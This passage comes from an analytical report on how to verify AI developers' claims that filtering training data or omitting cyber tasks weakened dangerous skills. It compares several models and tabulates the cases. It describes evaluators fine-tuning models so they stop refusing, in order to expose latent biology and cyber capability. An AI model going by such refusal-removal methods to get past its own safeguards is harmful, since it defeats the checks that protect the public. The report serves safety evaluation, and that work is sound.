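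For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the weapons-related filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI published no otherwise identical model without these changes, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full biology datasets. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. The comparison doesn't show whether the filters worked, because o4-mini may have been trained on filtered data too.

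Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with either, so, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well it would have predicted the excluded viruses if trained on them. The evidence is better for ESM3-open, a protein model. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company excluded virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues cite research in which this substantially weakened the model on viral proteins and did little damage elsewhere.

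An average can mislead even when a filtered model is compared with an unfiltered twin. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for their own models, a single virus family accounted for most of the largest model's drop in performance, and performance on some other families barely changed. A developer who reported only the average might give the impression that the filter worked against viruses in general.

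Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Its test results illustrate what happens without a twin.

| Test, safeguards off | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a flaw found | 31.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 3.07 | 4.18 | 5.56 |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 8.8% | 13.2% | 68.8% |

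(Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 found nothing in 38.5 per cent of OSS-Fuzz targets, so the 38.5 per cent shown earlier as its success rate should probably be 61.5.)

Sonnet 5 is generally more capable than Sonnet 4.6, yet it scored 12.5 points lower on CyberGym. With 1,507 tasks, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. On OSS-Fuzz, it scored 23 points higher. Someone could therefore argue that leaving out cyber tasks had worked by quoting only the CyberGym result, or that it had failed by quoting only the OSS-Fuzz result.

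Leaving cyber tasks out of training can't by itself explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, because Anthropic left them out for both models. The gap looks like better evidence of restraint, especially since Anthropic considers the models' biological capabilities broadly comparable, but a fair comparison would need a model of equal general ability that was trained on cyber tasks. Anthropic didn't calculate its general capability index for Sonnet 5, because the model doesn't advance the company's frontier, so outsiders can't easily find a suitable match.

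### Having an outsider repeat it

OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its work on gpt-oss. METR (2025) reviewed the testing method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR believes OpenAI at least partially addressed all six that METR had marked as most urgent. One concerned a test of how well models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. METR also wanted training data that more closely resembled the test, so OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had inserted errors.

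SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These results are slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, on which gpt-oss mostly scored below o3.

Neither exercise retrained the model without the filter, which is the experiment that matters for the capability profile. "Independently reviewed" can mean anything from reading a company's report to running its model. Anyone can repeat the fine-tuning of gpt-oss because its weights are public, but outsiders can't produce an unfiltered version without OpenAI's corpus. OpenAI hasn't said how much text its filter removed, so outsiders also can't judge how ambitious the filtering was.

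Checking closed models depends more on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic says it gives some external evaluators versions of its models with and without training against harmful behaviour, which helps them tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. If Anthropic claimed to have limited a skill, it would also have to let evaluators fine-tune the model under supervision and compare it with an otherwise identical model without the limit, so that they could test the claim.

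The outsider should choose the tests before seeing any results. Suppose a model's skill hasn't changed, but each of ten independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing drop by luck. There is then a 40 per cent chance that at least one test shows such a drop, and a company free to choose which result to report could publish that one.

### The cases side by side

The table groups the cases by what the developer changed. The last column lists any later recovery of the skill, through fine-tuning or in a newer model.

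| Case | What the developer removed | Evidence of an effect | Cost elsewhere | Skill restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data excluded** | | | | |
| gpt-oss | Weapons-related text; about half of several biology datasets | None visible from the halving; filter not tested separately | None visible against o4-mini | Biology scores rose with fine-tuning, partly because refusals stopped |
| Anthropic's research models | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hazard score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | None significant; mathematics noisy | Not tested |
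| Evo 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Weak on human viruses, but no twin | Unknown without a twin | Partly |
| ESM3-open | Viral data and some proteins from listed agents | Substantially weaker on viral proteins | Little | Yes in similar models |
| **Tasks omitted or skill reduced** | | | | |
| Opus 4.7 | Some cyber skill, by an undisclosed method | Mixed | Programming still improved | No published attempt |
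| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | Deliberate cyber practice | Opus 5 behind Mythos 5 at exploits, but no twin | Unknown without a twin | Opus 5 gained much that Opus 4.8 lacked |
| Sonnet 5 | Deliberate cyber practice | One test fell from Sonnet 4.6, three rose | Unknown without a twin | No published attempt |
| **Access restricted** | | | | |
| Fable 5 | Nothing from the model | Blocks most cyber requests | Harmless requests blocked too | Mythos 5 already has the full skill |

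In the table, developers removed only data about weapons or viruses from the training of released models, and the only tasks they left out involved cybersecurity. This fits the earlier evidence that filtering suits specialised facts. It may also reflect which risks companies worry about, since the table contains no attempt to limit training in persuasion or long unsupervised work.

The effects are easiest to see in models small enough to train twice. A second full pretraining run would be very expensive for a frontier developer, but it could pretrain pairs of models at a modest size, as Anthropic did. Testing the omission of cyber tasks would require only the twin experiment suggested earlier for Opus 5, which uses the same pretrained model for both twins.

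### Cases missing from the table

The search for cases did not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers, so their absence from the table is not evidence about them either way. Maiwald and colleagues cite the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemma as examples of data filtering in production models, so both companies may belong in the first group. The citation alone doesn't establish what they removed, whether removing it weakened a dangerous skill, or what downsides the filtering had.

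The search also didn't cover whether any developer has deliberately put a safety-relevant skill ahead of general progress. GPT-6 Cyber isn't a clear example, because OpenAI released it two months after the general model it builds on, and both attackers and defenders could use its skills. Two teams have trained gpt-oss-120b to forecast better, but they started from a finished model and weren't deciding which skills a frontier company would develop first.

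The same five steps would test a claim of this kind, but the developer's incentives are reversed. A developer that says it has advanced software verification early wants the score to look high, so a tester should check for leaked test questions and for help from tools the comparison model didn't have. The tester should also put as much effort into eliciting verification skill from the comparison model as from the developer's model. If both models improve equally with better prompts and tools, the developer may have built a better testing system without changing the order in which its models gain skills.
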